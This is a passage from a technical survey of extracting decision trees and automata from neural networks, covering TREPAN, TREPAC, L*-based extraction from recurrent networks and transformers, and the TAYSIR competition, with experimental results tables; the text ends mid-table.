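TREPAN's splits can be *m-of-n* tests, which hold if at least m of n listed conditions are true. The five-input network above outputs "yes" exactly when x₁ is true and at least two of x₂, x₃ and "not x₅" are true. Expressing this takes six ordinary splits but only two m-of-n splits. To build an m-of-n test, TREPAN starts with the best single condition and adds others one at a time. With each addition, it keeps m the same or raises it by one, whichever separates the classes better.

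**Finished leaves.** TREPAN queries the network about more instances at a leaf until

Pr[p < 1 − ε] < δ,

where p is the true proportion of the leaf's most common class. Craven and Shavlik set both ε and δ to 0.05. If every answer is the same, 59 queries are enough by an exact calculation, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. This is a PAC guarantee for a single leaf. It allows the leaf to be wrong about 5% of the instances that reach it, provided they come from the distribution that TREPAN draws from.

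Craven and Shavlik limited every tree to 15 internal nodes, the number in a complete tree with four levels of splits. TREPAN used at least 1,000 instances to choose each split.

### Results on four datasets

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on networks with at most one hidden layer of up to 40 units. The tasks were to diagnose heart disease (303 examples), recognise promoters in DNA (468), recognise the parts of DNA that code for proteins (20,000), and predict the party of members of Congress from their votes (435). For comparison, they ran C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns a tree directly from the data.

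| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | C4.5 internal nodes | TREPAN internal nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

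TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four tasks, and the difference was statistically significant on all but the promoter task. They also had fewer internal nodes, although an m-of-n test takes longer to read than an ordinary one. These results were strong by 1990s standards, and TREPAN achieved them while treating the network purely as a black box.

Even at the reported levels of fidelity, the tree and the network disagree on many cases. In the protein-coding experiment, they disagreed on about 380 of the roughly 5,000 cases in each test set.

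Raising the size limit would not have removed all of these disagreements. The average tree was well below the limit of 15 internal nodes on every task, so at least some runs must have ended with an empty queue. In those runs every leaf had passed the 95% test, yet average fidelity on the promoters was only 85.7%. This is probably because the leaves were tested on instances whose features were drawn independently, while the test set contained real DNA, in which neighbouring positions can depend on each other.

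### Growing towards disagreement without searching for it

TREPAN resembles a refinement loop because it sends its queries to the parts of the tree where it estimates the most disagreement with the network. But it searches for a region with many disagreements rather than an input that proves the hypothesis wrong, and it compares the tree and network on individual instances only to calculate a percentage. If they disagree on 20 of 1,000 instances at a leaf, the leaf passes the test and TREPAN never returns to it, whereas a refinement loop could learn from those 20 counterexamples.

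TREPAN also never revises a split. In Craven and Shavlik, in *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining*, the two describe its output as a nested sequence of trees, each of which differs from the one before only below the node just expanded. Suppose TREPAN used ordinary splits on the five-input network and happened to put x₂ at the root instead of x₁. The smallest exact tree would then have seven splits instead of six, and no later query could bring it back to six. Without a size limit this only wastes space. With one, the wasted splits can leave some disagreements beyond repair. (VIPER, a later method, avoids this by training a new tree on pooled data.)

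TREPAN stops when its leaves look pure enough or the tree reaches its size limit. Neither condition tests whether the tree is equivalent to the network, as an equivalence query in L\* would. L\* also adds a state only when the target's answers to queries prove that the state is needed, whereas TREPAN chooses the split that best separates a random sample.

There is a good case for TREPAN's approach when the tree has to be small. A counterexample doesn't show how many similar inputs exist, so a loop that weights every counterexample equally could use up 15 splits on rare cases. TREPAN ranks nodes by their share of all disagreements, which puts the splits where they help most often. But rare disagreements stay in the tree, and someone auditing a network for dangerous exceptions may care about those.

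*Supervised Feature Compression based on Counterfactual Analysis* (Piccialli, Romero Morales and Salvatore, 2022) comes a little closer to a search for counterexamples. The method starts from inputs that the source model classifies correctly and computes the smallest change to each that changes the model's classification. The changed values become candidate thresholds for a surrogate tree. The changed inputs lie at the source model's decision boundary, which is a sensible place to look, but the method computes them without using any hypothesis, so whether the surrogate is wrong at one of them is a matter of chance.

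### What more sampling converges to

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, also draw new instances at every node, and they prove what happens as the number of instances grows. They first fit a distribution P, a mixture of Gaussians, to the training inputs. The features are independent within each Gaussian, but the mixture can still capture some of the dependence between them.

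The tests on a path limit each feature to an interval, so the inputs that reach a node form a box. The algorithm picks a component of the mixture according to how much of its probability lies in the box, then draws each feature from a normal distribution cut off at the box's edges, so every draw reaches the node. An older method, born-again trees, draws from the whole distribution and discards the draws that don't reach the node. If one draw in 1,000 reaches it, getting 1,000 usable instances takes about a million draws.

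For a node with path conditions C, the algorithm estimates the weighted impurity

I(C) = Pr[C] × (1 − Σ Pr[f(x) = y | C]²),

where f is the source model and the sum runs over the classes y. The gain of a split is I(C) minus the impurities of the two children, and the algorithm expands the leaf with the largest gain. The factor Pr[C] plays the same part as reach in TREPAN. The invented nodes A and B happen to have the same weighted impurity in a two-class problem, 0.0384, so the choice between them would depend on which one has the better split available.

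With infinitely many instances, the procedure would produce what Bastani and colleagues call the *exact greedy tree*, T\*. They prove that, for trees of a fixed depth and any ε and δ, some finite number of instances per node is enough for the extracted tree to agree with T\* on at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs from P, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The extracted tree converges to T\*, not to the source model. T\* is built by choosing the split that looks best at each step, and its size is fixed in advance. In the lending example with only one split allowed, T\* is wrong about some applicants, and more sampling only makes the algorithm more likely to return this wrong tree.

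Even convergence to T\* can be slow. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from a model that predicts diabetes risk from 384 features, and counted how often the corresponding nodes of two trees had identical splits. The share was 52% with 2,000 instances and 67% with 20,000. For born-again trees, it was 22% and 25%.

The fidelity gains over CART, a standard tree learner given only the original inputs and the source model's labels for them, were consistent but often small. The new trees won on all twelve combinations of dataset and source model. For the three neural networks trained to classify, fidelity rose from 0.949 to 0.956, from 0.964 to 0.997 and from 0.820 to 0.842. (These are F₁ scores, which combine precision and recall, so they are not directly comparable with TREPAN's percentages.)

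Trees with similar fidelity can perform very differently, as in a control task from *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017). The source model balanced a pole on a moving cart and earned a reward of 200. The extracted tree chose the same action as the source model in 86.8% of test states, and the CART tree did so in 83.8%. When the trees controlled the cart themselves, the extracted tree earned 190 and the CART tree 35.6. Fidelity counts all disagreements equally, whether or not they make the pole fall.

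An extracted tree can also leave out a pattern in the source model's predictions. The same paper studies random forests that predict students' grades on a 20-point scale, with gender among the features. Gender appeared in seven of the ten extracted trees, and the corresponding forests' average predictions for male and female students differed by 0.31 to 0.70 points. Gender was absent from the other three trees, but their forests' average predictions still differed by 0.11 to 0.32 points. A feature's absence from the extracted tree therefore does not show that the source model ignores it.

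### TREPAC and its guarantee

Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, wanted a guarantee about the source model itself. Their algorithm, TREPAC, takes its name and general design from TREPAN but queries differently. It draws one random sample of m inputs, has the source model label them, and grows a tree on this sample without further queries. It stops when the tree misclassifies at most k of the m inputs, when the tree reaches its size limit, or when no leaf is worth expanding.

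Giving up TREPAN's targeted queries makes a PAC guarantee easier to prove. The proof is easiest when all inputs come independently from one fixed distribution, and drawing extra inputs at particular leaves changes that distribution. Ozaki and colleagues leave combining targeted queries with a PAC guarantee for future work.

The standard guarantee for a finite set of M possible trees is short enough to derive in full. Suppose a tree disagrees with the source model on more than a fraction ε of inputs. The probability that it agrees on all m random inputs is then less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). The probability that any such bad tree gets through is therefore at most M × e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no more than δ gives

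m ≥ (1/ε) × ln(M/δ).

A small tree rarely fits the whole sample, so Ozaki and colleagues set out to allow k mistakes. Their theorem requires m ≥ k/ε and

m ≥ (1/ε) × [ln(M(k + 1)ε^(1−k)/δ) + k] + k.

The proof has two mistakes. Partway through, it reaches a correct-looking condition with m on both sides:

ε(m − k) ≥ ln(M(k + 1)/δ) + k × ln(em/k) + ln ε.

The proof then replaces the m on the right by k/ε, the smallest value m can take. Because the right side grows with m, this makes the condition easier to satisfy. A sample can therefore meet the final formula without meeting the original condition. With the paper's settings of k = 10, ε = 0.2, δ = 0.1 and trees with three splits, the formula gives m = 277. The original condition fails at that value, since its left side is 53.4 and its right side is 70.5.

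The other mistake is the claim that εʲ is never larger than ε for j from 0 to k, which fails for j = 0 because ε⁰ is 1. This puts an extra factor of ε inside the logarithm and makes the theorem false when k = 0. If there are only two candidate trees, one exactly right and one wrong on slightly more than 1% of inputs, and ε and δ are both 0.01, the formula gives a sample size of 70 inputs. The wrong tree agrees with the source model on all 70 with a probability of about 49%, but under the theorem that probability should be at most 1%. The standard bound gives 530 inputs.

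The flaw in the proof matters less in the paper's experiments because ε is large. Ozaki and colleagues use n²² as a rough figure for the number of trees with n splits. With this figure, the standard bound for k = 0 and three splits gives 133 inputs instead of their 124. For the tree with three splits and k = 10, calculating the binomial probabilities directly shows that the guarantee still holds, because the chance that any tree with more than 20% error makes at most 10 mistakes on 277 inputs is below 1 in 10,000.

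The theorem also assumes the realizable case. The probability argument does not need this. Without it, however, there may be no tree with k or fewer mistakes, and then the theorem has nothing to say about the tree one actually gets. The usual fallback is a different standard bound,

m ≥ ln(2M/δ)/(2ε²),

which keeps the error on the sample within ε of the true error for every tree at once. With three splits and the same ε and δ, it asks for 340 inputs.

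### Gender bias in BERT models

Ozaki and colleagues used TREPAC to look for gender bias in four language models, two versions of BERT and two of RoBERTa, which predict a missing word in a sentence. Each sentence gave a person's occupation and period and place of birth, but left out the pronoun. The trees predicted whether the model would choose "he" or "she", and they split mainly on occupation. The most frequent rule predicted "she" for "nurse", and others predicted "he" for "industrialist", "footballer" and "boxer". An earlier study that used an Angluin-style algorithm to learn rules from the same models had found similar biases.

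The experiment is an odd demonstration of a sampling guarantee because it has so few possible inputs. Five periods, nine places and eight occupations make only 360 possible sentences, while the samples ranged from 124 to 546 draws. RoBERTa-base took about 11 minutes to label 409 sentences, so labelling each of the 360 once would have taken less than 10 minutes and given an exact answer.

Ozaki and colleagues checked their results by computing the true errors over all 360 sentences. With k = 10 and 409 draws, the trees disagreed with BERT-large on about 3 sentences, with RoBERTa-large on 10, with BERT-base on 15 and with RoBERTa-base on 20. The guarantee allowed up to 72. Comparing a tree with the model on every possible input is an exact equivalence query, and the 20 sentences for RoBERTa-base are its counterexamples. TREPAC has no step that uses them to correct the tree.

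## What happened when the loop was run on recurrent networks?

A recurrent network's *hidden state* is the list of numbers it uses as memory and updates after each symbol. The two common designs, the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit), differ in how they update this list. A recurrent network that accepts or rejects strings works much like a DFA, except that its states are points in a space with many dimensions. Weiss and colleagues were, as far as they knew, the first to use such a network as the teacher for L\*. Most of their work went into the equivalence query.

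### A second automaton to check the first

Since the 1990s, researchers had extracted automata from recurrent networks by dividing the space of hidden states into regions and treating each region as a state. In 1996, Omlin and Giles divided the range of each number in the hidden state into equal intervals. This worked for hidden states of 8 numbers, but with 50 numbers, even two intervals per number give 2⁵⁰ regions, more than a quadrillion. Other methods grouped the observed hidden states into clusters, but researchers had to choose the number of clusters beforehand. Neither approach could detect when a region was too coarse.

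Weiss and colleagues use regions only to look for counterexamples, and they split a region only when they have to. Their search starts from the network's initial hidden state and runs the network on every possible next symbol. Each new region it reaches becomes a state of a second automaton. The first hidden state to reach a region determines whether the corresponding automaton state accepts and where its transitions lead. The search also follows the same strings through L\*'s hypothesis and records which hypothesis state corresponds to each region.

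If the network and the hypothesis classify one of these strings differently, the string is a counterexample. A region can also be paired with two different hypothesis states, which cannot happen if the two automata are equivalent. The search then takes a suffix that separates the two hypothesis states, appends it to the strings that led to the region, and runs the network on the extended strings. If the hypothesis misclassifies any of them, L\* gets a counterexample. If it classifies them all correctly, the region has merged hidden states that the network treats differently, and the search splits it.

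Suppose a network has perfectly learned the language used earlier, in which the number of 1s is divisible by 3. Its hidden state is a single number: 0.9 if the number of 1s is divisible by 3, 0.2 if the remainder is 1, and 0.4 if the remainder is 2. The network accepts when the hidden state is above 0.5. The hypothesis is the incorrect two-state automaton from the first L\* table, which accepts only strings without 1s. The search begins with a single region.

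A conflict can lead the search to split a region. Suppose that on the empty string, the network's state is 0.9 and the hypothesis is in its accepting state. On the string 1, the network's state is 0.2, which is in the same region, but the hypothesis is in its rejecting state. The empty suffix separates the two hypothesis states, so the search compares the empty string with 1. The network and the hypothesis both accept the empty string and reject 1. The region therefore groups two network states that need to be separated, and the search splits it, say at 0.55.

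Suppose there is also a split at 0.3, so that 0.2 and 0.4 lie in different regions. The search then continues from 11 to 111, which returns the network to 0.9, in the region paired with the accepting state. The hypothesis is still in its rejecting state. Because of this conflict, the search compares the empty string with 111. The network accepts both, but the hypothesis rejects 111, so 111 is a counterexample.

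Without the split at 0.3, L\* would have stopped with a wrong answer. The strings 1 and 11 would share a region, and the search would not continue from 11 because it had already explored that region. The second automaton would then have the same two states as the hypothesis, and the search would find no conflict. Weiss and colleagues caution that agreement between the two automata does not prove that either matches the network.

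They took two precautions against stopping too early. They gave the search one accepted and one rejected string to check at every equivalence query, and they made the first split divide the space along up to ten dimensions at once, which gives up to 1,024 regions. Each later split adds one region, using a support vector machine, a classifier that separates the hidden states with as wide a margin as it can.

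The same team later ran the loop without such precautions on GRU networks trained on random 10-state languages. It usually accepted its first hypothesis. The extracted automata had about two states on average and agreed with the networks on 54% to 60% of strings. The search had found no counterexamples because it relied on a very coarse abstraction of the network.

### Small regular languages

The first test used the seven Tomita grammars, a standard benchmark of languages over 0 and 1 whose DFAs have at most five states. Weiss and colleagues trained one GRU network on each grammar, and the loop recovered the correct automaton from every network in under two seconds. This is a weak test of the search because the team later found that random sampling also recovered all seven automata, in about ten seconds each.

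They then generated nine random 10-state DFAs over three symbols, trained a GRU network on each, and allowed 30 seconds per extraction. Six runs hit the time limit. Eight of the nine extracted automata had 10 or 11 states, and the ninth had 155. Average agreement with the networks was at least 99.8% on strings of 1,000 symbols, although the training strings had at most 26.

In a wider set of 54 runs, which included LSTMs and smaller languages, Weiss and colleagues counted 36 that reached equivalence on exactly the language the network was meant to learn. The sizes they list support this count, since exactly 36 of the extracted automata have as many states as the target. But at least ten of those 36 came from runs that hit the time limit, where the loop had apparently found the right automaton and was still looking for counterexamples.

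A larger repetition by the same team shows how much depends on the network's training. These are the results for 10-state languages, averaged over ten runs per row:

| Network | Numbers per layer | Network's test accuracy | States extracted | Counterexamples used | Agreement at length 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 50 | 91% | 67.8 | 5.2 | 88% |
| LSTM | 100 | 99% | 23.4 | 4.6 | 99% |
| LSTM | 500 | 100% | 10.0 | 4.0 | 100% |
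| GRU | 50 | 94% | 76.2 | 5.6 | 92% |
| GRU | 100 | 100% | 23.3 | 4.7 | 100% |
| GRU | 500 | 100% | 10.0 | 3.8 | 100% |

Imperfect learning hurt extraction, but network size did not, and the largest networks gave the cleanest automata. The number of counterexamples hardly differs between rows, but the number of states differs by a factor of more than seven, so one or two extra counterexamples can make the automaton much larger.

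The older methods did worse on these languages. Cutting each dimension in two often produced automata with tens of thousands of states that still lacked many transitions. Clustering did about as well as the loop on GRU networks trained on the five-state languages, but much worse on most of the LSTMs.

### Balanced parentheses

No DFA can recognise all strings of balanced parentheses, because that takes unlimited counting. A DFA that is right up to depth d needs d + 2 states, one for each depth from 0 to d and one for rejection. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM on this language, with the letters a to z as filler. Both networks classified all of their roughly 44,700 training strings correctly. The loop ran for 400 seconds on each, once with the search through hidden states and once with random strings:

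| Network | Search | Depth reached | Agreement on training strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | hidden states | 8 | 99.98% |
| GRU | random strings | 2 | 87.12% |
| LSTM | hidden states | 8 | 99.98% |
| LSTM | random strings | 3 | 94.19% |

Until late in the GRU run, every hypothesis recognised balanced parentheses up to some depth, and each counterexample raised that depth by one. The hidden-state search found short counterexamples such as (()) and ((())), usually within a few seconds. Random strings over a 28-symbol alphabet are hardly ever both nested and balanced. On the LSTM, random sampling took 231.5 seconds to find its third counterexample, a 24-symbol string made up mostly of filler letters.

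Each of these repairs corrects infinitely many strings at the new depth. But there is always a greater depth, so if the network counted perfectly, the loop would add one level per round and never finish.

The GRU did not count parentheses perfectly. The second-to-last counterexample was an unbalanced string that the network accepted, and the next hypothesis no longer described balanced parentheses up to any depth. After that, making the automaton more faithful to the network would make it a worse description of balanced parentheses.

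One remedy is to use a more expressive surrogate. In 2021, Barbot and colleagues adapted L\* to extract grammars for nested languages from recurrent networks. Da Silva and Yovine show that two grammar rules are enough for balanced brackets of any depth. They also note that the 2021 method treats every badly bracketed string as rejected without running the network on it. That method would have missed the GRU's mistake, because the string that exposed it was unbalanced.

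### Long counterexamples

Weiss and colleagues found that long counterexamples often made the hypothesis much larger without improving it much on other strings, so their search returns the shortest counterexample it has. L\* has to examine how the network handles the pieces of a counterexample, and a long string is more likely to expose quirks of the network.

A later experiment by the same team shows that a long counterexample can stall L\*. They trained a GRU language model, which predicts the next symbol, on strings with three kinds of brackets. They turned it into an acceptor by rejecting any string containing a symbol to which the model gave a probability below 1%. When they drew counterexamples from the model's own predictions, the first one had 57 symbols, and L\* did not produce another hypothesis in the rest of the 400-second run. With a limit of 10 symbols, the same procedure produced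 23 automata.

If the network is irregular, short counterexamples only delay the point at which the extracted automaton becomes hard to read. With the hidden-state search, the 24th hypothesis for this model was a readable automaton with 26 states that handled many nestings up to depth 3. The next counterexample, [([])], led to an automaton with 47 states, partly because the model also accepted badly nested strings such as [([a]]).

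### The email network

The email network, which made no mistakes on its training and test sets, was an LSTM. Weiss and colleagues trained it on 40,000 strings, half of them simple email addresses and half not, and tested it on 2,000 more. These are the counterexample they supplied and the seven that the loop found:

| Counterexample | Search time (seconds) | Network | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
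| 0@m.com | supplied | accepts | accept |
| @@y.net | 2.93 | rejects | reject |
| 25.net | 1.60 | accepts | reject |
| 5x.nem | 2.34 | accepts | reject |
| 0ch.nom | 8.01 | rejects | reject |
| 9s.not | 3.29 | rejects | reject |
| 2hs.net | 3.56 | accepts | reject |
| @cp.net | 4.43 | rejects | reject |

The network misclassifies three of these strings, and the mistakes are obvious because none of the strings contains an @ sign. The test set had missed them because there are about three billion six-symbol strings over this alphabet, and because the negative examples were probably the wrong kind. Many were real addresses with a few characters changed, and a string like "25.net" doesn't closely resemble any address.

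The extraction failed. After 178 seconds, L\* proposed an automaton with 134 states, although a DFA for the intended addresses needs only about a dozen. The 134-state automaton's accuracy on the training set was close to random guessing. The search found a counterexample in 4.43 seconds, and L\* then spent more than 200 seconds refining the automaton without finishing before the 400-second limit. Searching for counterexamples took only about 26 seconds of the whole run.

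Weiss and colleagues suspect that the network had learned something too complicated for any small DFA. The run partly supports this, since a hypothesis with 134 states rules out an exact match by any smaller DFA. But a small DFA might still agree with the network on most strings of interest. L\* cannot search for such a DFA because it treats every output as exact, including odd ones that may be noise.

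The same run succeeded as a test of the network. It found clear mistakes within seconds, while random sampling found none in 400 seconds. The final automaton doesn't matter for this purpose, because anyone can confirm a mistake by running the network on one string. But somebody must know the correct answer, because not every counterexample is a mistake by the network.

The second reading seems better for this network, but it does not apply to every network with irregularities. Weiss and colleagues trained another LSTM to accept strings in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order, with letters scattered among them. After 9.5 seconds, L\* proposed the correct automaton for that language. The search then ran for another 85 seconds before finding that the network accepted "aca11". With a one-minute limit, the loop would have returned that automaton and missed the network's mistake.

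That run also ended at the time limit, with 118 states, but the automaton agreed with the network on every training string, half of which were positive. Extraction from a GRU trained on simple lists in JSON, a common data format, gave an automaton with 441 states that also agreed with the network on the whole training set. Both extractions succeeded in terms of fidelity, but a person would struggle to read the automata.

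### What more time buys

If a run stops at its time limit, it is natural to ask whether a longer one would have converged. The same team later tried this on networks that had learned their languages badly, with test accuracies between 74% and 79%. The targets had ten states and ten symbols. These are averages over ten LSTMs with 50 numbers per layer:

| Time limit (seconds) | States | Counterexamples | Agreement at length 1,000 |
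|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 116 | 5.9 | 85% |
| 100 | 178 | 6.8 | 86% |
| 200 | 300 | 7.5 | 86% |
| 500 | 466 | 8.0 | 88% |
| 1,000 | 810 | 9.1 | 90% |

Running the loop twenty times as long cut disagreement from about 15% to 10% and made the automaton seven times as large. Convergence at this rate is too slow to be useful. Equivalence queries took less than 1.5 seconds on average, so finding counterexamples was not the bottleneck. In every 1,000-second run, a single repair took at least 314 seconds as L\* filled in its growing table.

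### Sampling with a limit on size

Franz Mayr and Sergio Yovine published a simpler version of the loop, also in 2018. It answers equivalence queries by testing random strings and does not use hidden states, so it works on any network that accepts or rejects strings. If the automaton agrees with the network on a large enough sample, it has a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee.

They also changed L\* to deal with networks that no small DFA matches. Their *bounded L\** limits the number of states and the length of queried strings, and returns its latest hypothesis when it reaches either limit. This hypothesis has not passed the equivalence test, so it lacks the usual guarantee, but its rate of disagreement with the network on a fresh random sample still gives an estimate of its error. For a network like the email one, this is more useful than a repair that never finishes.

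The parentheses experiment shows the weakness of this approach. Random strings over 28 symbols are almost all unbalanced, so an automaton that handles only two levels of nesting can be nearly perfect on them. The automaton extracted from the GRU using random sampling disagreed with the network on about 13% of the training strings, where balanced strings were common.

### Automata with probabilities

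Many recurrent networks give a probability for each possible next symbol instead of accepting or rejecting. The matching surrogate is a *weighted automaton*, whose transitions carry numbers. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav extended their work to such networks in 2019. The cells of their table hold next-symbol probabilities, and two prefixes can share a state if each probability in one prefix's row is within a chosen tolerance of the matching probability in the other's.

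The tolerance is necessary because a network almost never produces exactly the same probability twice. It also means that L\*'s termination proof no longer applies. With a tolerance of 0.05, a row with probability 0.50 matches one with 0.55, which matches one with 0.60, but the rows with 0.50 and 0.60 do not match. So there is no single correct way to group prefixes into states, and the number of states depends on the tolerance and on how the algorithm forms its groups. In return, the algorithm can ignore small irregularities that would ruin an exact extraction. On the measures used, the resulting automata were often better than those from spectral learning, which computes a weighted automaton by factoring a large matrix of probabilities.

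In 2020, Okudono and colleagues returned to searching through hidden states. They fit a regression that predicts the weighted automaton's state from the network's hidden state, and used it to choose which strings to check as possible counterexamples. The regression only ranks candidates, so finding no counterexample again does not prove that the automaton and the network are equivalent.

### Recent work

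In *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud replaced the support vector machines with flat cuts. When two hidden states conflict, their method splits the region with a flat boundary halfway between them. They trained small LSTMs and GRUs on 27 regular languages, including the Tomita grammars, and limited each extraction to ten seconds. For 25 of the 27 LSTMs and 23 of the 27 GRUs, the extracted automaton matched the network on every string tested. The flat cuts were significantly faster than support vector machines, and accuracy was comparable to that of the 2018 method.

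These networks were easier targets than the email network. The strings had at most 15 symbols, and a two-symbol alphabet allows only 65,534 such strings, so a perfect score left little room for undetected errors. The tests also don't measure what happens on longer strings.

Their clearest failure had a different cause from the email case. It involved a language that accepts a string if the fifth symbol from the end is 1. The LSTM had learned this language with 99% accuracy, but the extracted automaton agreed with the LSTM on only 68% of strings. A DFA needs 32 states to remember the last five symbols, and the run ended with 28. The network was nearly regular and the loop ran out of time, so a timeout alone does not show that a network is too irregular for an automaton to be extracted from it.

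Some networks may not need a counterexample search. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) studies networks that track whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, and reads an automaton directly from their hidden states. If two strings lead to exactly the same hidden state, every continuation has the same effect on both, so merging them is always safe. If the network can reach only finitely many hidden states, the resulting automaton matches it on every string. This is a much stronger result than agreement between regions, which only group nearby hidden states.

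L\* also assumes a finite alphabet, while many recurrent networks take lists of decimal numbers as input. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) deals with this by extracting automata that can handle infinite alphabets. Its method is passive, meaning it learns from a fixed dataset without counterexample queries.

State-space models are a newer kind of recurrent network that updates its hidden state with a linear formula. Fishell, Kouteili and Santolucito (2026), in *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning*, prove that every Moore machine, an automaton with an output attached to each state, can be written exactly as such a model. In their construction, the hidden state has a 1 in the current state's position and 0 elsewhere, and each input adds the difference between the next state and the current one. To keep the formula linear, the input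 has to encode the current state as well as the symbol, so the proof does not cover a model that receives only symbols.

An exact match is therefore possible in principle, but training may not produce one. When Fishell and colleagues trained state-space models from random starting values, the models needed orders of magnitude more data than automata learning and failed to learn the state structure. They also ran L\*, but it queried the original automaton rather than a trained state-space model, so their experiments do not test whether the loop could extract an automaton from such a model.

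## Can the loop recover automata or programs from transformers and language models?

Weiss and colleagues' counterexample search follows a recurrent network's hidden state from one symbol to the next. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, processes all the symbols of a string in parallel and has no such state. Each position collects information from other positions through *attention*, a weighted average whose weights depend on the positions' contents. A symbol's starting vector also depends on its place in the string, so the same symbol can have different effects at positions 5 and 50.

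Transformers also have a maximum input length, so they can accept only finitely many strings. Some DFA therefore always matches the network exactly, but it may need a separate state for almost every string. Large vocabularies also enlarge the table that L\* has to fill, because it needs an extension row for every combination of state and symbol. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 *tokens* (words and pieces of words), so even a ten-state hypothesis would need about 500,000 extension rows.

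Membership queries work as before, but the search for counterexamples needs replacing.

### Two substitutes for the hidden state

Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, trained BERT-type transformers, which classify a whole string at once, on 16 regular languages. They then trained a recurrent network, which does have a hidden state, to give the same answers as the transformer and to end each string with a hidden state close to the vector from which the transformer computes its answer. They ran L\* and the partition-based search on this recurrent network.

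On eight of the 16 languages, the extracted DFA agreed with the transformer on every test string. These are some of the other results, with one of the perfect ones for comparison:

| Language | Transformer's accuracy | Imitation's agreement with transformer | DFA's agreement with transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No "000" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Brackets nested up to 4 deep | 95.6% | 95.6% | 95.4% |
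| Tomita 3 | 92.2% | 90.0% | 97.3% |
| Binary multiples of 3 | 47.8% | 65.3% | 69.1% |
| Parity | 50.1% | 49.9% | 99.6% |

If a DFA matched the imitation exactly, the last two columns would be identical, so the gap between them is a lower limit on how often the DFA and the imitation disagree. The gap is about 7 percentage points for Tomita 3 and almost 50 for Parity, the language that depends on whether the number of 1s is odd or even. The Parity DFA agrees with the transformer almost perfectly, but it cannot be a good copy of the imitation, which is the network L\* was learning from. Possibly the transformer gave nearly every string the same answer, and the loop stopped at a tiny automaton that happened to do the same.

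For languages that the transformers had not fully learned, the DFAs had around 30 states, although the intended language needs fewer than 10. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the transformers memorised long patterns instead of finding the simple rule. That may be right, but some of the extra states could come from the imitation.

Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, consider the imitation unnecessary. The partition-based search needs a vector for each string, but the network doesn't have to compute that vector one symbol at a time. They use the transformer's activations just before its output layer as this vector. To find the state a string reaches after one more symbol, they run the transformer on the longer string.

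They trained one-layer transformers on strings of 32 symbols to predict which state the target automaton is in after each symbol. They then extracted Moore machines, with a limit of 30 seconds per run, and tested them on strings of 100 symbols. The percentages below cover only the last ten positions of each string, and every figure is an average over three transformers:

| Language | Transformer's accuracy | Machine's agreement with transformer | Average length before they disagree | Runs that found the target |
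|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1s | 100% | 100% | 101 | 3 of 3 |
| Starts with 1 | 65.0% | 65.0% | 59.7 | 2 of 3 |
| Moves on a line of 2 squares | 100% | 100% | 101 | 3 of 3 |
| Moves on a line of 3 squares | 95.0% | 95.0% | 77.1 | 3 of 3 |
| Brackets, depth 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 88.1 | 3 of 3 |
| Brackets, depth 2 | 100% | 100% | 45.0 | 3 of 3 |
| Parity | 45.8% | 49.6% | 17.9 | 2 of 3 |

(The maximum length is 101 because each string begins with a start marker.)

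When the extracted machine is the target, its agreement with the transformer equals the transformer's accuracy, so the two columns are often identical. A score on only the last ten positions can miss earlier mistakes. On the depth-2 brackets, the transformer got all of those positions right, but its first mistake came after 45 positions on average. Most test strings had probably broken the bracket rule for good by the end, and from then on the correct answer never changes.

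The loop failed worst on Parity. In two of the three runs, it returned the correct two-state machine in less than a quarter of a second, although the transformers had not learned Parity. They were reliable only on short strings, and near the end of long ones they did no better than guessing. The loop stopped because its search starts from short strings, where the transformer and the machine agree. A few random strings of 100 symbols would almost certainly have produced a counterexample. On the email network, by contrast, the loop's search found counterexamples that random sampling missed.

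Adriaensen and Maene conclude that their method finds the correct automaton whenever the transformer has learned the language. The table supports this, but the method can also find the correct automaton when the transformer hasn't learned the language, so finding it is not evidence that the transformer has.

The method did expose a different training failure. Some automata have a "garbage" state, which they enter once no continuation of the string can be accepted. Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers only on accepted strings, so the training data never reached this state. For the languages "only 1s" and "starts with 1", the transformers' accuracy fell to 0% and 41.7%, but the extracted machines agreed with the transformers on 100% of the positions tested. These machines were the target automata without the garbage state, which the transformers had failed to learn.

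### The TAYSIR competition

In spring 2023, the TAYSIR competition tested extraction methods on networks that the competitors had not trained. Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues (2023) report in *TAYSIR Competition* that they chose 21 networks from more than 10,000. Eleven classified strings and ten assigned probabilities to them. More than 40 teams registered and seven submitted surrogates. Only two of the 21 networks were transformers, so the results are mostly about recurrent networks.

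Half of the score was the surrogate's error against the network's output, and the other half was the surrogate's memory use and running time relative to the network's. Readability did not count. Large automata did well under these rules because a DFA with 1,000 states and ten symbols takes up only 37 kilobytes.

The winners were Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023), in *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers*. They ran automata learning on each network as a black box and answered equivalence queries by testing. Besides L\* they used KV, which adds one state per round, so when no small DFA matched a network they could stop after a chosen number of rounds and still have a usable automaton.

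These are some of their results on the classifiers, with error rates from the organisers:

| Network | Type | States | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | transformer | 2 | 0% |
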